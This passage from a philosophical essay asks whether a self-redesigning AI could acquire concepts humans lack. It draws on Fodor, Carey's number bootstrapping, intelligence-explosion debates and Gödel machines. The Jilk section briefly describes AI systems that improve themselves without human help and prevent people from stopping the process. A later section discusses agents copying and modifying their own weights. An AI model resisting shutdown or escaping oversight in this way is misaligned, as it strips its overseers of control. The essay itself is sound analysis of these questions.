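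Now suppose the learner has a name for "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two bits is true. It can combine the first two bits, then combine the result with the third, and so on through all 20 bits in 19 steps. The name doesn't let the learner express anything new, because exclusive or is equivalent to four NANDs. Replacing each exclusive or with four NANDs gives a 76-step method, so the learner could already express parity concisely, provided it could store and reuse intermediate results.

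A circuit of 76 NANDs for the parity of 20 bits would have been very hard to find, however. If each step can use any of the 20 bits or any earlier result, there are more than 10²³⁹ ways to connect 76 NANDs, compared with fewer than 10⁵⁰ ways to connect 19 exclusive ors. Many of these give the same function, but both numbers are still far too large for a blind search. The learner could instead work up to the answer. With two bits there are only 2,700 ways to connect four NANDs, so it could try them all, find exclusive or and name it. It could then build the parity of three bits from two exclusive ors, and add one more for each further bit. It would still need a reason to keep exclusive or rather than the other functions it found, such as a few examples of the parity of two bits.

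Qualitative superintelligence is defined by what humans cannot do in practice, so concepts that are hard to find may matter more than concepts that are impossible to express. A mind could meet this definition without gaining expressive power if it routinely found and used ideas that humans could state only at unmanageable length. Qualitative superintelligence therefore remains possible even if Fodor is right that no learner can increase its expressive power.

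### Learning a concept without stating it first

Margolis and Laurence answer the 2008 argument with the example of a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches her classmates, builds a description of the sequence and corrects it each time they repeat the dance. Eventually she realises that only one move is missing, just before the final turn. She has already confirmed everything else, so when she puts the whole description together for the first time, she knows that it is right. She learned the concept by testing hypotheses, none of which contained the finished concept.

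A machine could likewise develop a large design by testing it piece by piece before it had a description of the whole. But the dancer already knew the individual moves, so her new concept combines old ones. The example doesn't show how anyone could get a new primitive concept.

In 2002, Laurence and Margolis turned to Fodor's own theory of what makes a concept about one thing rather than another. On this theory, the concept *zebra* is about zebras because zebras reliably cause people to use it. A horse in bad light may also cause someone to use the concept, but only because zebras do. Laurence and Margolis call whatever keeps this connection in place a sustaining mechanism. For animals, it is typically knowledge of how the animal looks and moves, together with an assumption that members of the species share some hidden nature. Someone who learns that the "zebra" was a horse will therefore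 stop calling it a zebra.

A person can build up a sustaining mechanism for the concept of a zebra by looking at zebras, without considering a hypothesis about what the concept means. The knowledge involved is not a definition, so the concept is still primitive, and the person can now think something that no combination of her earlier concepts expressed. The psychologist Steven Pinker has compared the mind to a typewriter, which can produce endless English sentences but never a Hebrew letter. If Laurence and Margolis are right, people are not limited in this way, because they can acquire new primitive concepts.

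Fodor objected that in such cases the person learns some facts about zebras but acquires the concept without learning it. This distinction may matter in psychology, but the forecast about AI requires only that a successor have the new concept, however it got it. The reply therefore transfers well to machines, because if a redesign gave a successor new detectors that responded reliably to something in the world, the successor could have a concept that its predecessor lacked. The main limitation is that the mechanism depends on contact with the thing the concept represents, and a machine in a closed loop has no such contact. Laurence and Margolis also admit that every current theory of what gives concepts their content faces serious difficulties, including the one they borrow from Fodor.

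### Naming something before understanding it

Weiskopf's *The origins of concepts* proposes another way to get a new primitive concept, which he calls coining. A child sees her father shave each morning and can think of a razor only as "the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face". She decides this kind of thing is worth keeping track of and coins a mental label for it. The description determines what the label refers to, but the label does not mean the same as the description. In a similar example from Weiskopf, vodka is Mary's favourite drink until she gives up alcohol. The description "Mary's favourite drink" then no longer picks out vodka, but the concept *vodka* still does.

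Critics could say that this only relabels old content. Weiskopf replies that being a razor is a different property from being what Daddy uses on his face, and that the child could not previously represent being a razor directly. He measures expressive power by the properties a thinker can represent directly, so he counts this as an increase.

By that measure it is an increase, but a smaller one than it sounds. The child may know almost nothing about razors. If the learner with only AND and OR could point at another machine and coin a label for "whatever that machine does to its input", the label might refer to NOT, but the learner still could not work out the NOT of anything. A superintelligent mind has to be able to use its concepts. Still, a thinker can collect what it learns under a label, so coining one could be the start of a usable concept.

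Weiskopf's discussion of mental architecture applies more directly to self-modification. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1984 that beliefs, goals and reasoning cannot alter a mind's functional architecture, the basic operations that its thinking runs on. Weiskopf distinguishes strong immutability, in which thinking can change neither the stock of primitive concepts nor the rules for combining them, from weak immutability, in which thinking can add concepts but cannot change the rules. Coining is compatible with the weak version. For example, a mind with no rule for adverbs could coin new nouns but not an adverb.

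Even weak immutability need not hold for a machine that can rewrite its own code, because the machine could conclude that it needs a new rule and install one. Weiskopf notes that people can also deliberately change their own architecture, for instance by getting drunk or using a hammer, though such changes do not always improve it. A machine would have more precise tools, so it could add a wider range of concepts than people can in Weiskopf's account. His account does not explain how the machine would know which rule to install, because coining starts with something the thinker has already noticed and can describe.

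### Universal machines and the text of *The Hobbit*

Rule and Piantadosi argue that Fodor was wrong about three things: expressive power, the structure of concepts and what it is to possess one.

On expressive power, Rule and Piantadosi begin with the fact that some very simple systems are Turing-universal, meaning that, given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any computer can. One example, Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for changing their colours. Rule and Piantadosi believe that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If a concept is a kind of computation, Fodor would be right that learning cannot increase a universal mind's expressive power, but only because such a mind can already express every possible concept.

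The claim of universality is easier to defend for machines than for people, since ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory. But a concept may be more than a computation. On the theory that Laurence and Margolis borrow, the concept *zebra* also requires a causal connection to zebras, which computation alone cannot create. This worry has much less force for mathematical and logical concepts.

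When a mind's memory is limited, learning can let it express thoughts it previously could not. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at once, so it cannot express a thought that needs six. If it names two chunks of three symbols each, it can express the thought by combining the names. Naming exclusive or helped the NAND learner for the same reason, and researchers have built programs that enlarge their own vocabularies in this way.

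A concept that doesn't break down into simpler concepts may still consist of simpler computations. For example, a computer represents the letter A with bits, even though A is not made of other letters. A learner might then reach a new primitive concept by trying out combinations of parts that are not themselves concepts. Similarly, engineers build AND and OR gates from transistors, and they can build a NOT gate from the same components. A machine limited to AND and OR could therefore gain NOT if it, or some process acting on it, could rewire its transistors. This reply suits machines better than people, because a machine can have direct access to its smallest parts, while a person cannot rearrange neurons at will.

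Rule and Piantadosi accept that this alone does not answer the 2008 argument, which doesn't depend on whether concepts have parts. Their answer to it is that possession comes in degrees. They estimate that the text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information and imagine several word processors, all of which can produce any text. One has only a keyboard, so the user must supply practically all of those bits. Another also has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and the user only has to press them in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. A third has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences. Putting those in order takes about 52,400 bits, so that program already holds about 91% of the information. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but for this program they used natural logarithms, and a count in bits needs logarithms to base 2. For a concept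 *c*, the general formula is

degree of possession = *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*),

where *T*(*c*) is the total information needed to specify the concept and *R*(*c*) is the part that the learner still has to get from its environment. Fodor had separated learning a concept from changing one's beliefs about concepts one already has. On this measure the separation breaks down, because evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable also reduces the information needed to select it.

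A defender of Fodor could reply that this replaces his notion of possession with a different one. The new notion is more useful for machines, because it allows for concepts that a system can express but does not yet have in any practical sense. One limitation is that it measures information in bits but not search time. The parity of 20 bits has a very short description, yet a learner that lacks the exclusive-or operation could search for it almost indefinitely. Another limitation is that Rule and Piantadosi include a thinker's own memory and imagination in the "environment", so a large *R*(*c*) doesn't show that the missing information has to come from outside the machine.

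### Jilk's case for human-like concepts

In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) asked what concepts a machine would need at the start. He argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could not sustain itself without a faculty of concepts and language much like the human one. In such an explosion, each system must be willing and able to produce a more intelligent successor without human help, and able to prevent people or earlier systems from stopping the process.

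The faculty Jilk had in mind links words, which are separate symbols, to meanings, which are graded, overlapping and based on perception and action. The links work in both directions, so seeing a bank brings the word "bank" to mind, and the word brings to mind what banks are like. Words and meanings also activate one another depending on context, and people use them to imagine the results of actions they have not taken.

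Jilk argued that human knowledge is unusable without this faculty, because people record it mainly in words, diagrams and tools. His example was a machine that has all the equations of physics, with explanations. To use the speed of light, it would have to know what light is, recognise the instruments that measure it and tell a physics textbook from a poem. A machine that couldn't do this would have to rediscover much of human knowledge, which took humans about 100,000 years to discover. Jilk expected a machine to be faster, but he did not think the result would look like an explosion. He argued that such a machine would also be bad at predicting how people might try to stop it.

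He allowed for some exceptions. A system might keep improving by changing only its software, though he thought it would then be limited to the computing power that people had given it or that it could find on the internet. He also could not rule out that some shortcut to the necessary knowledge exists, but thought a system would need extraordinary luck to find it.

In 2017 Jilk judged that no AI had the faculty. Older symbolic programs used words that weren't connected to the world. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had rich perceptual categories, but its symbols were crude and did not interact. Its links also ran in only one direction.

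Language models have made much of this assessment out of date. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text, so words influence one another in roughly the graded way that Jilk described. Many models can also work with images, explain the physics of light, follow a manual and write working software from an English description. Whether they have the faculty Jilk had in mind is still debatable, because he thought concepts had to be grounded in experience of the world, and models get most of their concepts from text.

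Whether language models have the faculty makes little difference to Jilk's main argument. If they do, AI now meets a condition that he thought it was far from meeting. If they don't, they are evidence against his premise that human knowledge is unusable without it. Either way, a self-improving system would not have to rediscover science from the beginning. An intelligence explosion still might not follow. Jilk considered the faculty necessary but not sufficient, and a system that writes software still depends on people to manufacture its chips.

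Starting from human concepts could also have a disadvantage. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people find relativity harder to learn than its content alone would explain, because they are used to thinking of time and space in Newtonian terms. In their formula, *R*(*c*) is then larger than *T*(*c*). A model trained on human writing may pick up similar habits of thought, which could make some non-human concepts harder to find. But Jilk required human-like concepts only as a minimum, and he thought a machine might do most of its thinking in some other way.

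## What animals, children and the history of science show

Some minds have gained concepts they once lacked. Ten thousand years ago nobody had the concept of a negative number or an electron, and today many people have both. Humans also share ancestors with chimpanzees, which seem unable to acquire either concept. Neither case closely matches an AI system that redesigns itself, because people can't edit their brains and evolution changes brains without deliberate design.

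### Hall's arguments about universal learners

For decades, programs designed to improve themselves stopped improving at a low level of ability, and many AI researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a fallacy. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agreed that existing programs had stalled, but asked whether every possible program must stall or whether some level of ability lets a learner keep improving without limit. He called this level universality.

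Animals give one reason to doubt that an AI could become qualitatively superintelligent by redesigning its own cognition. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens, but the concepts they can form have a clear ceiling. Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Perhaps humans have a higher ceiling. Children learn quickly, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world, and no human has ever gone into runaway self-improvement.

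Another reason is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some conclusions over others that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a learner has to discover a rule that gives true or false for each of the eight combinations of three bits, and it has seen the right answer for seven. Exactly two rules fit, and they disagree about the eighth combination, so a learner with no preference between rules can only guess. A strong preference, such as one for simple rules, makes learning fast when it suits the problem but may prevent the learner from finding the right answer when it doesn't. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful has limited scope.

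On the other side, Hall points to how different humans are from chimpanzees. He put the world's chimpanzee population at about 100,000, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. The two species have almost the same genes, yet humans live all over the planet and chimpanzees are endangered. Hall thinks a difference this large needs a qualitative explanation, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would provide one. Cumulative culture is another possible explanation. Levy argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that a capacity for it is central to human success. If each generation can add to what the last one knew, a small difference between individual brains could lead to a very large difference between species.

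Hall found the example of the scientific community most persuasive. Science as a whole is not bound by an individual scientist's limited memory, slow learning or death, and it has repeatedly replaced its basic concepts. Hall replied to the argument from inductive bias that a scientist with the wrong bias may never recover from it, but a community can try many biases until one fits. He added that people who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that works like a scientific community. He concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. If human intelligence is universal, people could in theory learn anything that any other universal learner could. Machines might be faster and have more memory, but they would "differ quantitatively and not qualitatively".

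Hall's argument about science supports only endless improvement, but his conclusion about machines requires a learner that can learn everything. A learner can improve forever without being able to do that, just as someone counting 2, 4, 6 and so on never reaches an odd number. People might also feel able to learn anything because they never think of the things they can't, which Hall compares to using a flashlight to look for darkness. And science has always relied on experiments, so even if it is a universal learner, it doesn't learn in a closed loop.

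Hall thought unlimited self-improvement would require a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than people feared. He also expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That forecast was wrong, since programming was among the first skilled jobs that language models did well.

### A dilemma about human limits

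The idea of a qualitatively superior mind faces a difficulty whether or not humans are universal learners. If they are, they can eventually learn any concept, and a machine's only advantages are speed and memory. Shanahan's strict kind of superintelligence, which more speed or size cannot produce, would then seem impossible. If humans are not universal learners, there may be concepts they could never grasp, however long they thought. An AI that starts with roughly human abilities may be unable to grasp those concepts either, in which case the missing-concepts objection applies again.

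The physicist David Deutsch argues for universality in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that any physical system can.
2. Thinking is a physical process, so whatever another mind does when it thinks is a computation.
3. A person can follow any program step by step, with pen and paper if necessary.
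4. So other minds can surpass people only in speed and memory, and technology can give people more of both.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and thinks that claiming something is beyond human understanding is no better than appealing to the supernatural. The move from step 3 to step 4 is doubtful, because someone who worked through a chess program by hand could beat a grandmaster without understanding a single move. Deutsch does not rely on computation alone, because he thinks people also have a creative ability to come up with explanations. But he accepts that nobody knows how it works, which makes it hard to check that it has no limits.

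Even if Deutsch is right, step 3 would take too long to be practical. A language model with 100 billion weights does around 200 billion arithmetic operations per token. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to compute one token. Qualitative superintelligence concerns what humans cannot do in practice, so it could exist even if every human were a universal learner, though it would then be qualitative only in a practical sense.

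In a 1989 paper on the mind-body problem, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that are closed to rats, and people may grasp some that are beyond both. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In his view, people know their experiences through introspection, but it doesn't reveal the brain, which they perceive only as an object in space. He thought theorizing wouldn't identify the property either, because people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as when they think of molecules as very small objects.

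The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This difference weakens the analogy with animals, though it doesn't prove that people can find the answer. A long history of failure doesn't show that a problem is beyond human understanding either, since people eventually solved many problems with a similar history.

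McGinn defines closure relative to a mind's ways of forming concepts, so if a machine can change those, what is closed to it can change too. A machine might also start with different gaps from ours. It could then have concepts that humans can't reach, even if it never became a universal learner, so the second half of the dilemma isn't fatal either.

### How children learn what "five" means

Number is the best-studied case of children acquiring concepts they seem to lack at first. The psychologist Susan Carey describes the evidence in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004). In the "give me N" task, an experimenter puts out a pile of objects, such as pennies, and asks the child for one, two, three or more. Children in every culture studied go through similar stages. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) gives the age for the last stage.

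| Stage | What the child does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting | Says "one, two, three…" while touching objects, without knowing what the words mean | Early in the third year of life |
| One-knower | Gives one penny for "one" and a handful for any other number | Lasts about six to nine months |
| Two-knower | Also gives two correctly, and a handful for anything larger | Lasts some months |
| Three-knower | Also gives three correctly | Lasts some months |
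| Counter | Uses counting to give any number on the list | Begins at about three and a half |

In the last step, a child who needed months to learn "two" and months more to learn "three" suddenly works out the rest of the number words together. If children who have taken this step give the wrong number of objects and the experimenter asks them to check, they add or remove objects as needed. Children at the earlier stages almost always add more, even if they were asked for four and have just counted six.

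Babies already have two ways of keeping track of quantity, but neither can represent a number like fifteen. One is approximate and depends on ratios, so seven-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. The other keeps a separate mental symbol for each object and has room for about three. A baby that sees three objects go into a box reaches in until it has found all three, but if it sees four go in, it may stop searching after taking out only one.

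According to Carey, children get beyond these systems in three steps. They memorise the list of number words as a string of sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". Then they learn "one", "two" and "three" from small sets and from grammar. Grammar seems to matter, because children who learn Chinese or Japanese, which don't mark singular and plural as English does, learn what "one" means several months later. Finally, they notice an analogy between moving one step along the list and adding one object to a set. From this they infer that if a word stands for *n* objects, the next word stands for *n* + 1. "Five" then means one more than four, which neither of the baby's systems could express.

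Carey regards this as an increase in expressive power. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she also rejects Fodor's premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating a new food may avoid that food from then on. It has learned from a single experience, without comparing hypotheses. The philosopher Georges Rey had objected that children possess all their later concepts from birth and only gradually become able to use them. Carey replies that nobody would deny that people "possess", in this sense, every concept they could eventually use, but that we still need to explain how concepts become available for thought. Her reply also applies to machines, since a concept that a system can use only after a redesign doesn't help it beforehand.

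### Does the explanation assume the concept?

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue that Carey's last step cannot give children the concept of number unless they already have it. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both infer that each next word in the list stands for one more object. Fran then learns the usual words after "nine", while a parent teaches Jan that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again. Jan says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for both eleven and twenty-one.

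Jan follows the inference as faithfully as Fran does, because each extra cookie takes her to the next word. Yet her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle. So the inference alone doesn't produce the concept of number, because it depends on what "next" means beyond the words a child has memorised, and the twins don't know that yet. Rips and colleagues give three conditions that would settle what "next" means. The first word never comes after another, no two words have the same successor, and the list contains only words that can be reached by counting from the first. But these conditions define the natural numbers, so a child who knew them would no longer need Carey's inference.

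Piantadosi and colleagues answered with a computer model. The model receives sets of objects paired with number words and looks for a rule that produces the right word for each set. It builds rules from a small stock of operations. It can recognise a set of exactly one, two or three objects, remove an object from a set, use "and", "or", "not" and "if", and move to the next or previous word on a list. A rule can also refer to itself. The stock contains no operation for adding one to a number. The best rule works like this:

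1. If the set contains one object, the answer is "one".
2. Otherwise, remove an object and use this same rule to find the word for what remains.
3. The answer is the next word on the list.

The rule takes a set of three ducks and removes one, then another, leaving a single duck. It labels that duck "one", so it labels two ducks "two" and three ducks "three".

The model chooses between rules with Bayes' theorem:

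P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule).

The last term favours short rules and adds a penalty for rules that refer to themselves. The other term favours rules that predict the words people use. With a list of ten words and the researchers' usual setting, each example has a probability of 0.775 if the rule gives the right word, 0.1 if it gives no word and 0.025 if it gives a wrong one. A rule therefore scores better if it gives no word for large sets than if it gives a guess.

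The researchers set the word frequencies to match recorded speech to children, in which small numbers are much more common. With little data, the model gave the highest probability to a rule that covered only "one". It then added "two" and "three", and finally jumped to the counting rule, as children do. After 200 examples, the most probable version of the counting rule had a probability of about 39%, followed by other versions that also counted correctly. One rule that stopped at "three" had a probability of about 1 in 150,000.

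When the researchers gave the model data from a circular system like Jan's, with five numbers, it learned that system instead, so they had not simply built in the ordinary numbers. The stages came in the same order over a wide range of penalties for self-reference, but the timing of the jump depended on the penalty. Without a penalty, the jump came too early.

This is a good answer to the claim that such learning is circular, though part of the problem remains. The model starts with a list and an operation that finds the next word, but it doesn't explain how a child learns that the list never loops back. Piantadosi and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a child who was sure that the numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then began again at zero, so at least one real child seems to have made a mistake like Jan's. The debate over Carey's account continues, and *Refining the role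 of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026) describes its mechanisms as somewhat obscure.

The model's success gives less support to Carey's claim about expressive power. Every rule it finds is a combination of operations it had from the start, just as exclusive-or was a combination of NANDs for the learner that had only NAND. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this, and think that children's new ideas may come from combining old abilities in new ways. If so, children's learning shows how a hard-to-find concept can become usable, but not that a mind can gain a concept it previously had no way to express.

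Das, Cheyette and colleagues object in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* that the 2012 model builds in everything the final system needs. In their own model, the learner notices that moves along the word list match additions to small sets, then turns the words themselves into a new system for representing quantity. This explains why extra practice in counting to three helps three-knowers make the jump, which models like the 2012 one do not explain. The objection still partly applies to their model, because the learner chooses from 75 candidate systems that the researchers specified in advance.

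In both models the learner needs a list of words, and children get theirs from other people. Carey reports that the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no counting words, have no representation of large exact numbers. Shusterman, Seevak and colleagues (2023) call it uncontroversial that children need specific input to learn what number words mean. This is weaker support for the objection about external information than it may appear, because a list of meaningless sounds contains almost no information about the world, and a computer could generate one instantly. Other people mostly give children a hint that this list, out of countless possible structures, is worth learning. A machine in a closed loop would have to discover that without the hint, which is a difficult search but doesn't obviously require measuring anything outside the machine.

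### Brains, culture and the pace of science

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human company never develop ordinary human abilities, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few ways to use their talent. On this view, civilisation creates new technology, including AI, and no single mind could replace it. Civilisation already improves itself, but Chollet thought that science advanced at a steady pace despite growing effort, because bottlenecks cancelled out the gains.

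Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any order. In such a world, a thousand heads in a row would say nothing about the next toss. In a more orderly world, a learner can use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as

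(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about two thirds. It works for coins with any bias, whereas a rule that always answers 73% works only for coins with that bias. A person is even more general and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. An inductive bias can therefore be very broad and still useful, which weakens the argument Hall considered for narrow learners.

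Yudkowsky's main example against the need for culture was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed what humans had learned about the game over many centuries. This shows that one system can outdo a whole cultural tradition, at least in a field where the rules always determine who won. Yudkowsky thought science might be similar, since humanity also taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens". But people learned science by experimenting on the world, and no list of rules could have determined which theories were right. Chollet's argument about upbringing is weaker for an AI that has already learned from human writing, because such a system starts with much of the culture he says it needs.

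The two also drew different conclusions from the history of growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. He broadly accepted that science had not sped up in recent decades, but he blamed human institutions and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch. We can't use economic growth or the pace of science to settle the question about new kinds of thought, because an economy can double by making more of the same goods, and a single new concept may matter more than a decade of routine papers.

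Yudkowsky's reply has another, more relevant example. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. People have since acquired that concept with essentially the same brains, so the concepts a society has at one time are a poor guide to the ones its members could acquire. The example also bears on the circularity objection, because a person in 1517 who could not have evaluated the design would still have noticed the running machine cooling the room.

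### Intelligence without a single scale

Hall, Chollet and Yudkowsky describe some minds as more intelligent than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that such comparisons have a clear meaning. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 2 for vision, and another scores 5 for each. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If vision counts double, the second has the higher average, 5 against about 4.3.

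Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, including some that people find easy. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks great ability at other tasks, just as optical illusions don't show that humans are unintelligent. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that people with such a score usually have.

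The lack of a single scale for intelligence is a problem for forecasts of exponential growth, since only a quantity with a scale can grow exponentially. It is less of a problem when one system is better than another at everything, because that system then ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. The claim about qualitative superintelligence doesn't need a scale, since a machine could meet the definition while being poor at many things. But without a single scale, there is less reason to assume that skill at designing AI and the ability to form new kinds of thought increase together, as Chalmers's second argument requires.

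### Minds that cannot edit themselves

Chollet argued that if a superior brain were enough for extraordinary power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have it. Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike for their differences to show much about this. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts and each was present in half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour an ability that so few people had, so complex abilities tend to be ones that nearly everyone shares. Even Newton's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's, so the range of human talent is weak evidence of what a different design could do.

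For a similar reason, Hall's observation that no human has ever exploded in intelligence is weak evidence that an AI system couldn't. People have improved their tools, notations and schools for thousands of years, but they have never been able to inspect their own learning procedure and replace it with a better one. We would therefore expect no explosion in humans even if a mind with that ability could have one.

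In the few million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, evolution changed the design of the brain so that it could acquire concepts like zero and infinity. Evolution has no concepts itself, so this is good evidence that changing a mind's machinery can make new concepts available to it even when nobody has stated them in advance, though evolution needed a vast number of lives to make this change.

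Children and scientists gain concepts by thinking, but their basic cognitive machinery stays the same. Evolution changed that machinery without any thought. A self-redesigning AI would have to change its own machinery by thinking, which no known animal or person has done. It would also have to find useful changes much more efficiently than evolution did.

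## Whether a system can model itself and judge its successor

To change its own machinery by thinking, a system needs a description of that machinery and a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Mathematicians showed in the 1930s and 1940s that a system can store a full description of itself, even though such a description would seem to have to contain itself. Judging a successor also seems circular, because the system must use its present abilities to judge something more able. The mathematical results on this second problem are more mixed, and they are easy to mistake for stronger results.

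### How a machine can contain its own description

In the late 1940s von Neumann tried to explain why machines seemed able to build only machines simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as their parents, and evolution has produced more complex ones. He suggested that the difference depends on a critical size. "There is a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative," he wrote, in a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote. Above that number, he thought, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so. By "complication" he meant roughly the potential to do things. He never defined it exactly or worked out the critical size, but he designed a machine that would be above it.

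The obvious difficulty is that a machine carrying its own blueprint would need a blueprint that included the blueprint, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the blueprint in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a text to copy. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, a controller, and a tape with a blueprint of those three parts but not of the tape. It reproduces in three steps:

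1. The copier makes two copies of the tape.
2. The constructor reads one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can now reproduce in its turn.

A fourth part could do something useful besides reproduction. If a random change improved the blueprint of that part, every descendant would inherit the improvement. Such machines can therefore become more complex without understanding anything about themselves, though something has to remove the harmful changes, which are far more common.

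The same trick works with text. An example is the instruction *write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it writes the same instruction again. A program that prints its own code, called a quine, works the same way.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938. Suppose *f* is any procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and gives the text of a program. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is some program *e* for which

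*e* and *f*(*e*) behave identically.

For example, let *f* turn any text into a program that prints the length of that text. The theorem then guarantees a program that prints its own length. In general, a programmer can include the step "obtain my own full code" in any program, and the program can carry it out without paradox or outside help.

A program can also simulate itself, within limits. Without a time limit, it would simulate itself simulating itself and never finish. With a limit of *T* steps it can finish, but the simulation takes at least *T* steps, so it covers only an early part of the program's own run. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A self-improving system can therefore have a perfect description of itself and still be unable to predict the effects of changing its code.

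### Introspection as a threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improvement has a critical size like von Neumann's, and that a system's ability to simulate and evaluate itself determines that size. Using Kleene's theorem, they construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited time, scores the result and modifies the code accordingly. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure.

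Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems in support. The first is that a finite series of modifications can turn a program of their standard form into any other program. The second is that a self-contained program that can direct its own modification towards any target must contain a working body, a description of that body and an interpreter for the description. Both theorems concern which programs a system can turn itself into and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, don't show that the changes will be improvements, which depends on how the system scores and selects them.

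The conjecture is plausible for a system that has to do everything itself, but less so for one with outside help. Evolution produced human brains from much simpler ones without any of the organisms simulating its own workings. They carried descriptions of themselves in their DNA, but the environment determined which variants survived and reproduced.

Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy knowledge of themselves, and describe conflicting evidence. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the second could not learn from the records. But a study of 21 models found no such advantage when models predicted their own judgements about grammar.

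They also see structural obstacles. They note that a model's weights take up far more space than the text it can read at once, and argue that any description of the weights would be approximate, so errors would build up over successive rounds. These obstacles seem less serious for an agent with access to its own files. The agent can copy its weights exactly, because computers store them as a finite series of bits. It also doesn't have to simulate itself in its own reasoning, because it can run a modified copy and observe what the copy does. The hard parts are choosing a promising change and judging the result.

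### A machine that demands proof

The strictest way to judge a change is to require a mathematical proof that it helps. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system on this principle, naming it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its initial software has one part that acts in the world by ordinary means, such as reinforcement learning, and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it may assume about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Describing its own code within that code is unproblematic, for the reason that a quine is possible. The search works as follows:

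1. The machine runs programs that write proofs, giving more time to short programs than to long ones.
2. Each program can propose a rewrite of the machine's code. It can extend a proof only by adding axioms, recorded observations or conclusions that follow by fixed rules, so no invalid step gets in.
3. The search succeeds when a proof ends with a statement of the form: utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search.
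4. The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of installing it or of leaving the code unchanged.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the search might find later. This follows because the alternative in step 3 includes all those later rewrites. The new program may still not be the best possible one. He assumed only that the axioms don't contradict one another. They could still be false, and a machine with false beliefs about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

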